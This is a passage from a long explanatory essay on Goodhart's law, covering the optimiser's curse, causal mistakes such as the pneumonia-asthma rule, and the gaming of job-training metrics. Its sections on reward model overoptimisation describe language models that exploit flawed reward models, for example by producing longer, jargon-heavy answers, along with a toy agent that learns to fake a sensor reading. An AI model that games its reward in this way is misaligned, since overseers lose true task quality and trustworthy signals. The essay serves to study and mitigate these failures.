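A model can fail at extreme values because it is too simple. Suppose a service has always given jobseekers between one and five coaching sessions, and the true benefit of w sessions is 10w − 0.2w². A straight line through the two ends of that range fits very well. At three sessions it predicts a benefit of 27.4, and the true benefit is 28.2. If a planner then lets a computer use the line to choose any number of sessions up to 50, it will choose 50, for a predicted benefit of 441. The true benefit is zero, because the squared term, which subtracts only 5 at five sessions,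 subtracts 500 at 50 and cancels the linear term. The best choice would have been 25 sessions, with a benefit of 125.

The other is a change of regime, where the model is correct for the observed range but a different process operates beyond it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More records from the usual range could reveal the curve in the coaching data, but they wouldn't help with a change of regime.

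Garrabrant gives an example in which a metric correlates well with the goal, but the option with the highest metric does poorly on the goal. Metric and goal follow a joint normal distribution, except that no option can lie outside a circle around the average. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 5. The goal rises by about 0.8 for every point of metric until this trend line meets the circle, at a metric of about 3.9 and a goal of about 3.1. Beyond that, an option with a metric of 4.5 can have a goal of at most 2.2, and one with a metric of 5 has a goal of zero. Almost no options lie that far out, so the boundary barely affects the correlation in a sample of ordinary size, but someone who searches enough options for the highest metric will end up at the boundary.

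### Choices the logs barely cover

A computer that learns a *policy*, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, often has to learn it from logs of what people did before, and these cover some actions much better than others. Suppose an employment service has run one large programme that got 60% of its 10,000 participants into lasting work. It has also tried 50 small programmes with ten people each, all with a true success rate of 50%. By luck alone, there is a 94% chance that at least one small programme shows eight or more successes out of ten. The computer would rank that programme above the large one and send the next thousand people to it.

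Picking the top score is a mistake here, unlike in the earlier example with 100 programmes, because the errors differ in size. The top score is more likely to go to an option with a large error, and the largest errors are in the options the service has hardly tried. For an action that never appears in the logs, the score is pure extrapolation, so the problem with the coaching sessions adds to the problem with small samples.

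The same thing can happen to a language model trained to raise a score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Before optimisation, the model gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward is a weighted average of acceptability and a spurious feature. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary output. But the rare answer has so much of the spurious feature that it gets the highest reward. Stronger optimisation therefore shifts probability from the best answer to the worst.

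### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this unfolds. They used language models of the GPT-3 generation, which are now dated, but later work still builds on the experiment's design. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the goal. This model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of about 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the gold score throughout.

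They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as P favours things that are rare under Q. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed two curves:

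best-of-n: R(d) = d(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(A − B·log d)

A and B are positive numbers that the researchers fitted to each experiment. The A term makes the gold score rise, and the B term eventually pulls it down. With invented values of A = 1 and B = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and fall back to zero at d = 5. The small reward model's own score kept climbing after the gold score had peaked.

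The researchers chose the form of the first curve from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to accurately predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so their gold scores declined less under optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

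Gao and colleagues note that if the only problem were independent normal error, the gold score would follow the formula for E[G | M = m] and never fall. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. It also used a model rather than people to provide the gold scores, so it left out the error that arises when people's ratings differ from what they want.

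### Later experiments

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also described these methods well. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

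But the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model scoring every answer ten points too high is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks the answers correctly. The paper also reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four patterns for methods that select among finished answers. The true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

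*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions and found that its accuracy declined almost from the start of training. The table shows three early points in the 476-step run, with accuracy measured on 84 test questions.

| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

After training, the researchers compared the model with its original version on 320 questions. It now got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and much more legal jargon. At step 45 the KL divergence was only about 0.007. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing KL figures across different methods, so one can't place this number on their curves. Still, the result shows that a model can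 get much worse while staying very close to its starting point.

Optimisation can have this effect without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi that searched for better prompts (the instructions given to a language model). One new prompt copied the wording of the reference explanations. This raised the match between them and the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

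### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy for the optimiser's curse is to shrink each score towards the average. In the example with 100 programmes, the service multiplies the winner's 3.55 by one half and gets an unbiased estimate of 1.77. The same programme still wins, because every score shrinks by the same fraction. In the example with small programmes, shrinking can change the winner. If the service adds 40 imaginary participants with a 50% success rate to every programme, eight successes out of ten become 28 out of 50, or 56%, while the large programme stays at 60% and wins.

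This is a simple version of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend, and it depends on choosing the right starting assumption. If the service assumes too much variation between programmes, it will shrink the scores too little. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) likewise finds that some bias remains when the assumption is wrong. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections for randomised experiments and found none that was always best. Leaving the winner's estimate uncorrected worked best when the treatments differed a lot, but using separate parts of the data for choosing and estimating worked better when they were similar.

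A second measure also helps if its error is independent of the first measure's error. The service can choose a programme with one measure and estimate its worth with the other. Because the second measure played no part in the choice, selection does not inflate its estimate. Alternatively, the service can choose by the average of the two. If they are equally noisy, the highest-scoring of 100 programmes is then worth 2.05 on average, compared with 1.77 using one measure.

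Measures with independent errors are hard to find. The service could check its payroll data with a telephone survey, but if both cover only month six, both will miss whatever happens later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that an average is as heavy-tailed as its most heavy-tailed component, so one measure with extreme errors can distort the average. They suggest more robust ways to combine measures.

### Holding back the search

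The other remedies limit optimisation pressure. *Quantilisation* means choosing at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This makes no option more than ten times as likely as before. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is a disaster, the chance of choosing a disaster is at most one in 1,000, however high its score. When the metric is sound, quantilisation gives a worse result than choosing the top score. In the example with 100 programmes, the average worth of the choice drops from 1.77 to about 1.2. The method also requires ordinary options that are mostly safe.

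Another option is pessimism about unfamiliar actions. The more uncertain an estimate is, the larger the penalty the computer subtracts from it. If the penalty is two standard errors, the small programme's 80% becomes about 48%, and the large programme's 60% becomes 59%. But a new programme that really is better will also lose, and the service will never collect the data that would show that it is better. The penalty is also only as good as the estimate of uncertainty, which is least reliable for situations that the logs don't cover.

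Training with human ratings commonly uses a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the model's output close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

Suppose the error is above 1,000 in one answer out of a billion, as under the power law with 1/x³. A new policy behaves as before 99% of the time and gives one of these extreme answers 1% of the time. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, for a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million, once in 100,000 times, gains at least as much for a divergence of about 0.0003. Using even larger errors can raise the average reward by any amount with almost no divergence, while nearly all the answers,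 and so their average true quality, stay the same. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, for a divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about the catastrophic case, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

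Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that optimisation can raise true quality without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality decline. Kwa and colleagues think that the error is not independent, and that the features that inflate a reward model's score also make answers worse. If so, a KL penalty may fail even when the tails are light. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early.

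Other penalties deal with part of the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the related Rényi divergence and proves that this keeps the reward bounded for a broad class of heavy tails. The guarantee covers only the reward, so results on the actual goal could still get worse. A designer could also cap the reward. But Kwa and colleagues point out that if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares, a capped reward gives the system no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

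Developers can also collect fresh feedback by pausing from time to time to train a new reward model on the current outputs. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that k rounds of this will add B·d·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

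All this suggests stopping somewhere between no optimisation and the maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this idea, called "Goldilocks' law". In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a flawed metric causes a catastrophe, unless people could specify the goal in astronomical detail. But if the system's capabilities are limited enough, there is a metric it can maximise to improve on the present, even when people provide very little information about the goal. A tool that ranks a dozen existing programmes is far from that catastrophe, though the risk grows if it can invent programmes and train against its own score over millions of rounds.

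Knowing where to stop is much harder. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that earlier studies often took the reward model as given and did not examine how much optimisation its training data could support. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. The evidence for that is weaker, since the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment improved over a long stretch of optimisation before it fell, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. But Maier and colleagues are right that the peak is hard to find. Gao and colleagues could see it because the gold model gave them the value of the goal at every step.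 The employment service could find its own peak only if it knew how people's working lives turned out under each version of its policy.

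## Acting on a correlation that is not a cause

A service with accurate records and a modest search can still go wrong if it mistakes a sign of success for a cause. Suppose jobseekers who file at least 20 applications a month are much more likely to find lasting work. A tool that can set requirements as well as pick programmes may then require everyone to file 20.

### Predicting and intervening

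Whether the rule helps depends on why people who file more applications find work more often. Suppose half of 1,000 jobseekers have strong prospects, perhaps because they left their last job recently. Of these, 70% find lasting work, compared with 30% of the other half. For simplicity, assume that applications don't affect anyone's chances, but people with strong prospects file more of them because they are more hopeful.

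| | File 20 or more | File fewer than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prospects | 400 people, 280 find work | 100 people, 70 find work |
| Weak prospects | 100 people, 30 find work | 400 people, 120 find work |
| Share who find work | 62% | 38% |

A model that uses only the number of applications predicts 62% for the first column and 38% for the second, and both predictions are correct. If the service makes everyone file 20, 500 people have more paperwork and the model predicts 62% for everyone, but the true figure stays at 50%.

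Statisticians have separate notation for the two quantities. P(work | 20 applications) is the share who find work among people who chose to file 20, here 62%. P(work | do(20 applications)) is the share who would find work if someone made everybody file 20, here 50%. Training on past records estimates the first. In reality, applications must help a little, since few people get a job without applying, so the second figure might be 53% or 58%, but we can't tell which from the bottom row of the table.

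The first figure is the right one for some purposes. A finance ministry that wants to forecast next year's benefit payments doesn't need to know why applications and work are correlated, as long as nobody changes the rules. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly hold that causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Someone who misunderstands the causes but only selects among existing cases may run into the regressional or extremal problem instead.

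### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that break the link between metric and goal. In the first, something drives both of them, and the service changes that shared cause:

applications (metric) ← job-search skill → lasting work (goal)

Suppose the service coaches everyone to the same high level of skill. The coaching succeeds, since applications and lasting work both increase. But applications no longer help predict who will find lasting work, so a service that kept ranking jobseekers by them would be ranking by luck. If skill explains four-fifths of the variation in both applications and lasting work before the coaching, and the rest is unrelated chance, the correlation between them falls from 0.8 to zero.

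The service can also intervene on a step between the goal and the metric:

a good match between worker and job (goal) → still on the payroll at month six → "yes" in the record (metric)

A job-matching service might record whether each person it places is still in the job at month six. People who suit their jobs tend to stay, so a "yes" is some evidence of a good match. If the service starts paying employers to keep everyone until month six, nearly every entry becomes a "yes", but the matches are no better and the record can no longer be used to tell good ones from bad ones.

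Finally, the service can set the metric directly, as it does with the rule about 20 applications:

prospects → lasting work (goal)
the service's rule → applications (metric)

Prospects used to influence the number of applications, but now the rule does instead. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't teach the pupils anything.

Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small version of this last case. A dog wants to go out without its coat when the sun shines. A barometer usually reads high before sunny weather, but the dog can also press a button that sets the reading to high. The best plan is to wait for a genuine high reading. Ashton trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the problem, ten times each. One found the best plan in all ten runs, with an average reward of 4.15.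 The other learned in all ten runs to press the button when the reading was low, with an average reward of 2.05.

Ashton suspects the second algorithm failed because the past steps it learned from left out the preceding action, which mixed genuine readings with button presses. An employment record has the same gap if it omits whether people filed applications by choice or because a rule required them to. The puzzle is deliberately crude, and Ashton thinks letting the algorithm observe its earlier actions may solve it.

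In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the question more generally. They conclude that a model that learns from causally connected data, without taking the connections into account, ends up optimising a metric that has separated from the goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic hidden factor that affects both metric and goal, like prospects in the table; a new one they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

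### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed to be hospitalized. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is often safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 adults hospitalized with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died.

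The predictions were very good. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on 4,352 patients whose records were not used in training. For seven of the methods, no more than two patients had died among the tenth rated safest, about 435 people. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used a program that learns readable rules. One set of rules rated 1,521 of the same test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them had died.

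But on one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program also learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because patients with asthma would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

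Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home (both figures are invented). The model predicts 5%, the hospital sends 100 such patients home, and 25 die instead of 5. Testing the model on more patients from the same records wouldn't have revealed the error, because those patients had been in intensive care too. The hospital's new records would eventually correct the mistake, but only because they would include the deaths of patients sent home.

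Nobody acted on the rule. Ambrosino and colleagues had also openly stated that using a model trained only on hospital patients means assuming that those with a very low death rate would do no worse at home. They planned to check this assumption against data that included people treated at home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided against using them on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have corrected the asthma problem but worried that nobody could read the network to find out what else it had learned. It might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received extra care. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a visible weight. The regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but a person could change that weight.

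Later work suggests the caution was justified. Two decades on, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more care. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list, and its speaker believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns.

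### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A prediction can also be accurate and safe to act on but do little good, because people can know who is likely to fail without knowing what would help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that estimated every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and the size of the school. School counsellors used the results to decide which new pupils to look at first.

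*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked the pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

To find out whether the labels helped pupils, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system labelled pupils high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. A pupil at 78.4% is practically the same as one at 78.6%, but the state advised schools to attend to the pupil at 78.4% sooner. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely reason.

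Being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a pupil's chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off between the two labels to be included. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of being labelled moderate risk rather than low risk was 2.2 points, with an interval that also included zero.

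This is far from proof that the system failed. Five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so the best guess is that the system helped substantially. The method also can't measure effects on pupils far from the cut-off. Still, after nearly a decade of use, the state had very little evidence that the predictions helped pupils, though it had precise evidence that they were accurate.

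Trials of similar systems elsewhere were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. Absence is a standard warning sign for dropping out, so the schools may have improved that sign without changing much else. The trial was too short to show whether more pupils would have graduated.

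One possible reason for the uncertain benefit in Wisconsin is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on a score or systematically record what they did. Perdomo and colleagues also think a lack of guidance and resources is a plausible explanation. Neglect of the website is a less likely one, because their estimate excludes districts that didn't log in at least once a year.

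The researchers put more weight on a different explanation, that finding the pupils at risk was never the hard part. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts. The researchers trained one model on all the available data on each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk, 61% of those identified by the first model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those identified by the second. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points in either group, the state's graduation rate will be the same whichever model the schools use.

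That is an assumption, and the data are too noisy to test it well. Choosing by school would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. But it would draw attention to remedies that can't be identified from individual scores, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a technology news site, that this approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

### Better predictions or more help

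If finding people isn't the bottleneck, an agency may do better to spend its money on helping more of them. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a *prediction-access ratio*, the benefit of slightly expanding access divided by the benefit of slightly improving the predictions. When benefits follow a normal distribution, the ratio is

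γ / α

where α is the share of people the agency can help and γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the model explains. Suppose the employment service can coach 5% of jobseekers, and its model explains 9% of the variation in how much coaching helps them. Then γ is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. Adding places is the better investment unless it costs more than six times as much as an equally small improvement in the model.

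The result applies to help that benefits most people who get it, such as tutoring or vaccines. Accuracy may be much more valuable for a risky medical procedure, because good predictions also protect people the procedure would harm.

Perdomo's model also favors prediction because its predictor directly estimates how much each person benefits from help. That benefit is y(1) − y(0), the outcome with help minus the outcome without it. Wisconsin's scores instead estimated the risk of not graduating. One pupil may be at high risk for reasons that tutoring can't fix, while another at moderate risk may need only a reliable bus to school. No record contains both outcomes for the same person, and Perdomo acknowledges that predicting the difference requires strong assumptions.

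*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) made a related comparison using the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for this kind of prediction. The aim was to find the roughly 15% of jobseekers who would be out of work for more than a year. An office with enough staff to see 10% of all jobseekers would reach 28% of that group. Seeing 25% of jobseekers would raise this to 56%, and the office would have to see about 40% to reach 75% of the group.

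At the capacity employment offices usually have, they could identify more of the target group by meeting slightly more people than by increasing the share of variation the model explained by the same amount. Better prediction helped most when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the full model. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count a jobseeker as a success once the office has identified them. Their data were not meant to test the causal question of whether the meeting then shortens anyone's unemployment.

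### How hard is it to get causes right?

Garrabrant's 2017 post makes causal errors sound fairly easy to avoid. It suggests using statistical methods to infer what causes what, and checking "that the proxy actually causes the goal" before acting on the proxy. Manheim quotes this advice in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* and disagrees. He thinks caution can deal with the regressional and extremal problems, but that causal mistakes are much harder to prevent.

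His first reason is that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of variables grows. Even randomised trials don't reveal the whole structure unless they test every combination of actions, and ten yes-or-no actions already have 1,024 combinations.

Manheim's other main reason is that an action can change the causal structure. Someone who kills birds to protect crops may find that the birds were eating the insects that destroy crops. Telling an AI system to keep its impact small wouldn't solve this, because the system would estimate its impact with the same mistaken model. He also expects tests to miss the problem. In most existing systems, people choose the available actions using their own understanding of causes, so the errors should appear only when a system can choose its actions more freely.

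One reader asked in what sense the problem was NP-hard, and Manheim conceded that computational complexity was not his field. He also acknowledged that an AI system might identify areas where causes are poorly understood and take extra care there. Another reader proposed that the system explain how its plan would raise the metric, so that people could reject a plan to improve happiness scores by hacking the questionnaire. Manheim replied that this works only where people understand the subject well enough to judge the explanation.

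Garrabrant's advice is reasonable for a service choosing between two programmes, because it needs to know only one effect and can ignore the rest of the causal structure. Manheim's objection is stronger for a tool that can combine requirements, subsidies and letters in any way. Ashton's barometer example gives Manheim some support, since one of two standard algorithms got even a tiny causal problem wrong every time.

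### Experiments and causal models

The most direct way to measure P(work | do(20 applications)) is a randomised trial. The service randomly selects half of a group, makes them file 20 applications and leaves the others alone. Because the split is random, both halves contain similar numbers of people with strong prospects, even if nobody has recorded who they are. In the example from the table, about 50% of each half would find work, and the apparent 24-point advantage would disappear.

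For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the service would need about 1,560 people in each half. It would also have to wait for the result, which is a serious problem when the goal is decades away. If everybody has to file more applications, they compete for the same vacancies, so a benefit in a small trial may shrink when the rule becomes national. A national rule can also change what people expect, as Lucas argued, and there is only one national economy to test it on.

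It would be unethical for a hospital to send asthma patients home at random to see how many died, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to get better training data is usually unacceptable. It may still be possible to test the tool without randomising care. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper and colleagues, 2005) cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources. The doctors did not have to follow the predictions.

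When a trial is impossible, researchers can build a causal model of what affects what and use it with existing data to estimate the effect of an action. In the applications example, they would compare people with the same prospects. Whether people file many applications or few, 70% of those with strong prospects find work and 30% of the others do, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. But this works only if the service has recorded everyone's prospects. If it has recorded people's ages and qualifications but not how hopeful they are, some of the false effect may remain.

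As with the bail records, the data must also include similar people who were treated differently. If hospitals had put every asthma patient in intensive care, the data couldn't show how those patients would have fared without it. The 2005 pneumonia study did have data on patients treated at home. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, whereas doctors had chosen it for 280. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following such advice nationally could save about $1.5 billion a year. The estimate assumed that patients the doctors had admitted would have fared equally well at home. They thought this assumption more plausible because the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk. But asthma patients had seemed to be at low risk because of their hospital care.

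A cut-off like Wisconsin's can stand in for a trial, but only for people near it. Using a readable model is an easier safeguard, and on the pneumonia data the newer readable model predicted slightly better than the unreadable methods that Caruana and colleagues compared it with. But this safeguard works only if a reader recognises the mistake. Doctors could spot the asthma rule because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A caseworker would probably leave in a rule that more applications lead to more work, because it sounds like common sense.

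## People and models that adapt to the metric

In the examples so far, jobseekers and colleges behaved as they did before the employment service adopted its metric. Once money or a place on a programme depends on the score, some of them will look for easy ways to raise it. This is called adversarial Goodhart, and it can happen without anyone breaking the rules.

### Knowing the metric, and being paid by it

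Suppose a college wants to sell profitable courses to the service, which buys those with the highest six-month employment. As before, M = G + ξ, and here the discrepancy ξ might come from holding a course next to a warehouse that hires everybody for the season. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent (here, the college) ranks its options by its own aim multiplied by ξ.

| Course the college could offer | Profit | ξ | Profit × ξ |
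|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Forklift licence | 8 | +30 | 240 |
| Shelf stacking | 2 | +35 | 70 |

The college offers the forklift course. If the course is really worth 40, it scores 70 and beats a rival's course that is worth 60 and has no discrepancy. The college looks for a high ξ only because it knows how the service chooses courses. If the service bought them at random, the college would offer bookkeeping. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the case closest to Campbell's law.

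In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by paying for the metric, which adds the metric, M, to the agent's existing goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an agent can respond. It can change something the metric's designers hadn't thought of varying, such as the number of cobras people breed in the story from colonial India. Or it can select harder among existing cases, as when a contractor paid per placement enrols people who would have found work anyway.

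### How job-training agencies met their targets

The Job Training Partnership Act provides much better evidence than the doubtful cobra story. It governed the main American training programme for disadvantaged people from 1982 until the late 1990s. About 620 local agencies ran the programme, and the government kept back 6% of the budget to reward those that met their targets and advise those that didn't. Congress wanted training to raise people's employment and earnings, but the awards depended on how many trainees had jobs and what they earned, not on how much the training had helped. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, explain that measuring the gain would have required a comparison group, and that administrators wanted quick results.

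Agencies reported whether each trainee had a job on the day they formally removed the trainee from the programme, and they could choose any day up to 90 days after the training ended. Their best strategy was to remove trainees with jobs at once and keep the others enrolled until they found work or the 90 days ran out. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) found in the records that agencies did this. Although it made trainees no more likely to have a job on any given day, it raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, according to the chapter on the subject in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

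Agencies could also choose which year a failure counted in. Suppose the target is 60%, an agency has already reported on 100 people, and ten more have finished training without finding a job. The table shows what it should do in June, the last month of the programme year.

| In work, of the 100 reported | Jobless trainees to report in June | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | All 10 | 63.6% |
| 63 | 5 | 60.0% |
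| 55 | All 10 | 50.0% |

With 70 in work, the agency can report every failure now, still meet the target, and start the next year with none. With 63, it reports as many as it can without missing the target. With 55, it has already lost this year's award, so it reports every failure now. Courty and Marschke's data fit this pattern. Agencies far above or far below the target in the closing months removed jobless trainees sooner than agencies close to it.

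Courty and Marschke concluded that delaying reports hurt the programme's true goal. Training raised earnings less at agencies that delayed reports more. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people trained in June gained less. Barnow and Smith call the apparent harm surprisingly large, though they point out that the estimate doesn't come from an experiment. Agencies that delayed their reports may have been worse run in other ways too.

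Heckman and colleagues' book includes a simple model of why such behaviour occurs. Effort e on a task raises the metric by m·e and the goal by v·e, and costs ½c·e². An agency that cares only about the metric gains most by choosing e = m/c, while the best choice for the goal is e = v/c. If m = 6, v = 2 and c = 2, the agency puts in three units of effort when one would be best. The agency misallocates effort, but the work still does some good. If v and c are both zero, the agency is only moving entries around, and the government could in principle correct the figures. The worst case is a task that costs something and either does nothing for the goal or harms it. According to Courty and Marschke's results, the June behaviour belongs to this last group.

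Agencies also manipulated enrolment, since only enrolled people counted. Some helped people look for work without enrolling them. If a person found a job, the agency quickly enrolled them, recorded a placement and removed them. Barnow and Smith report interviews at 12 sites with people whom agencies had accepted but never enrolled; 53% had received some service. In 1992 the government required agencies to count anyone who received a substantial service, including job-search help.

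By then it had also stopped measuring employment on the day of removal and started measuring it about three months later. Administrators told Courty and Marschke that caseworkers responded by keeping track of people for those three months, offering them childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and encouraging employers to keep them on. After the third month, caseworkers made no further contact. Some of this help was probably useful, but its timing suggests that agencies gave it to improve their results on the metric.

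The evidence that agencies picked the easiest people to help is weaker. In Tennessee in 1987, 70.7% of participants found a job, and one estimate is that 61.6% would have done so if eligible people had joined at random. But some of that difference may come from who chose to apply. In Corpus Christi, Texas, where researchers had reliable data on all the applicants, the staff tended to accept people with worse prospects, which the researchers attributed to a "social worker mentality". Professional values can therefore sometimes outweigh a metric, even when money depends on it.

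Other public services have had similar trouble. When American hospitals had to publish report cards on their results, they treated fewer severely ill patients, according to a study reviewed in Heckman and colleagues' book. After Chicago began holding its schools accountable for test scores, pupils' mathematics and reading results rose sharply, but teachers spent less effort on science and social studies and placed more pupils in special education. The gain in reading may well have been worthwhile. These studies show that the metric changed behaviour, but most of them don't establish whether people were worse off overall.

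### Setting rules for people who will respond

Designers who expect people to react to a rule can account for the reaction before they publish the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-player game. "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. "Contestant" sees the rule and may spend resources to change the facts about himself before Jury applies it. Jury wants its decisions to match what was true of Contestant before any change, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much.

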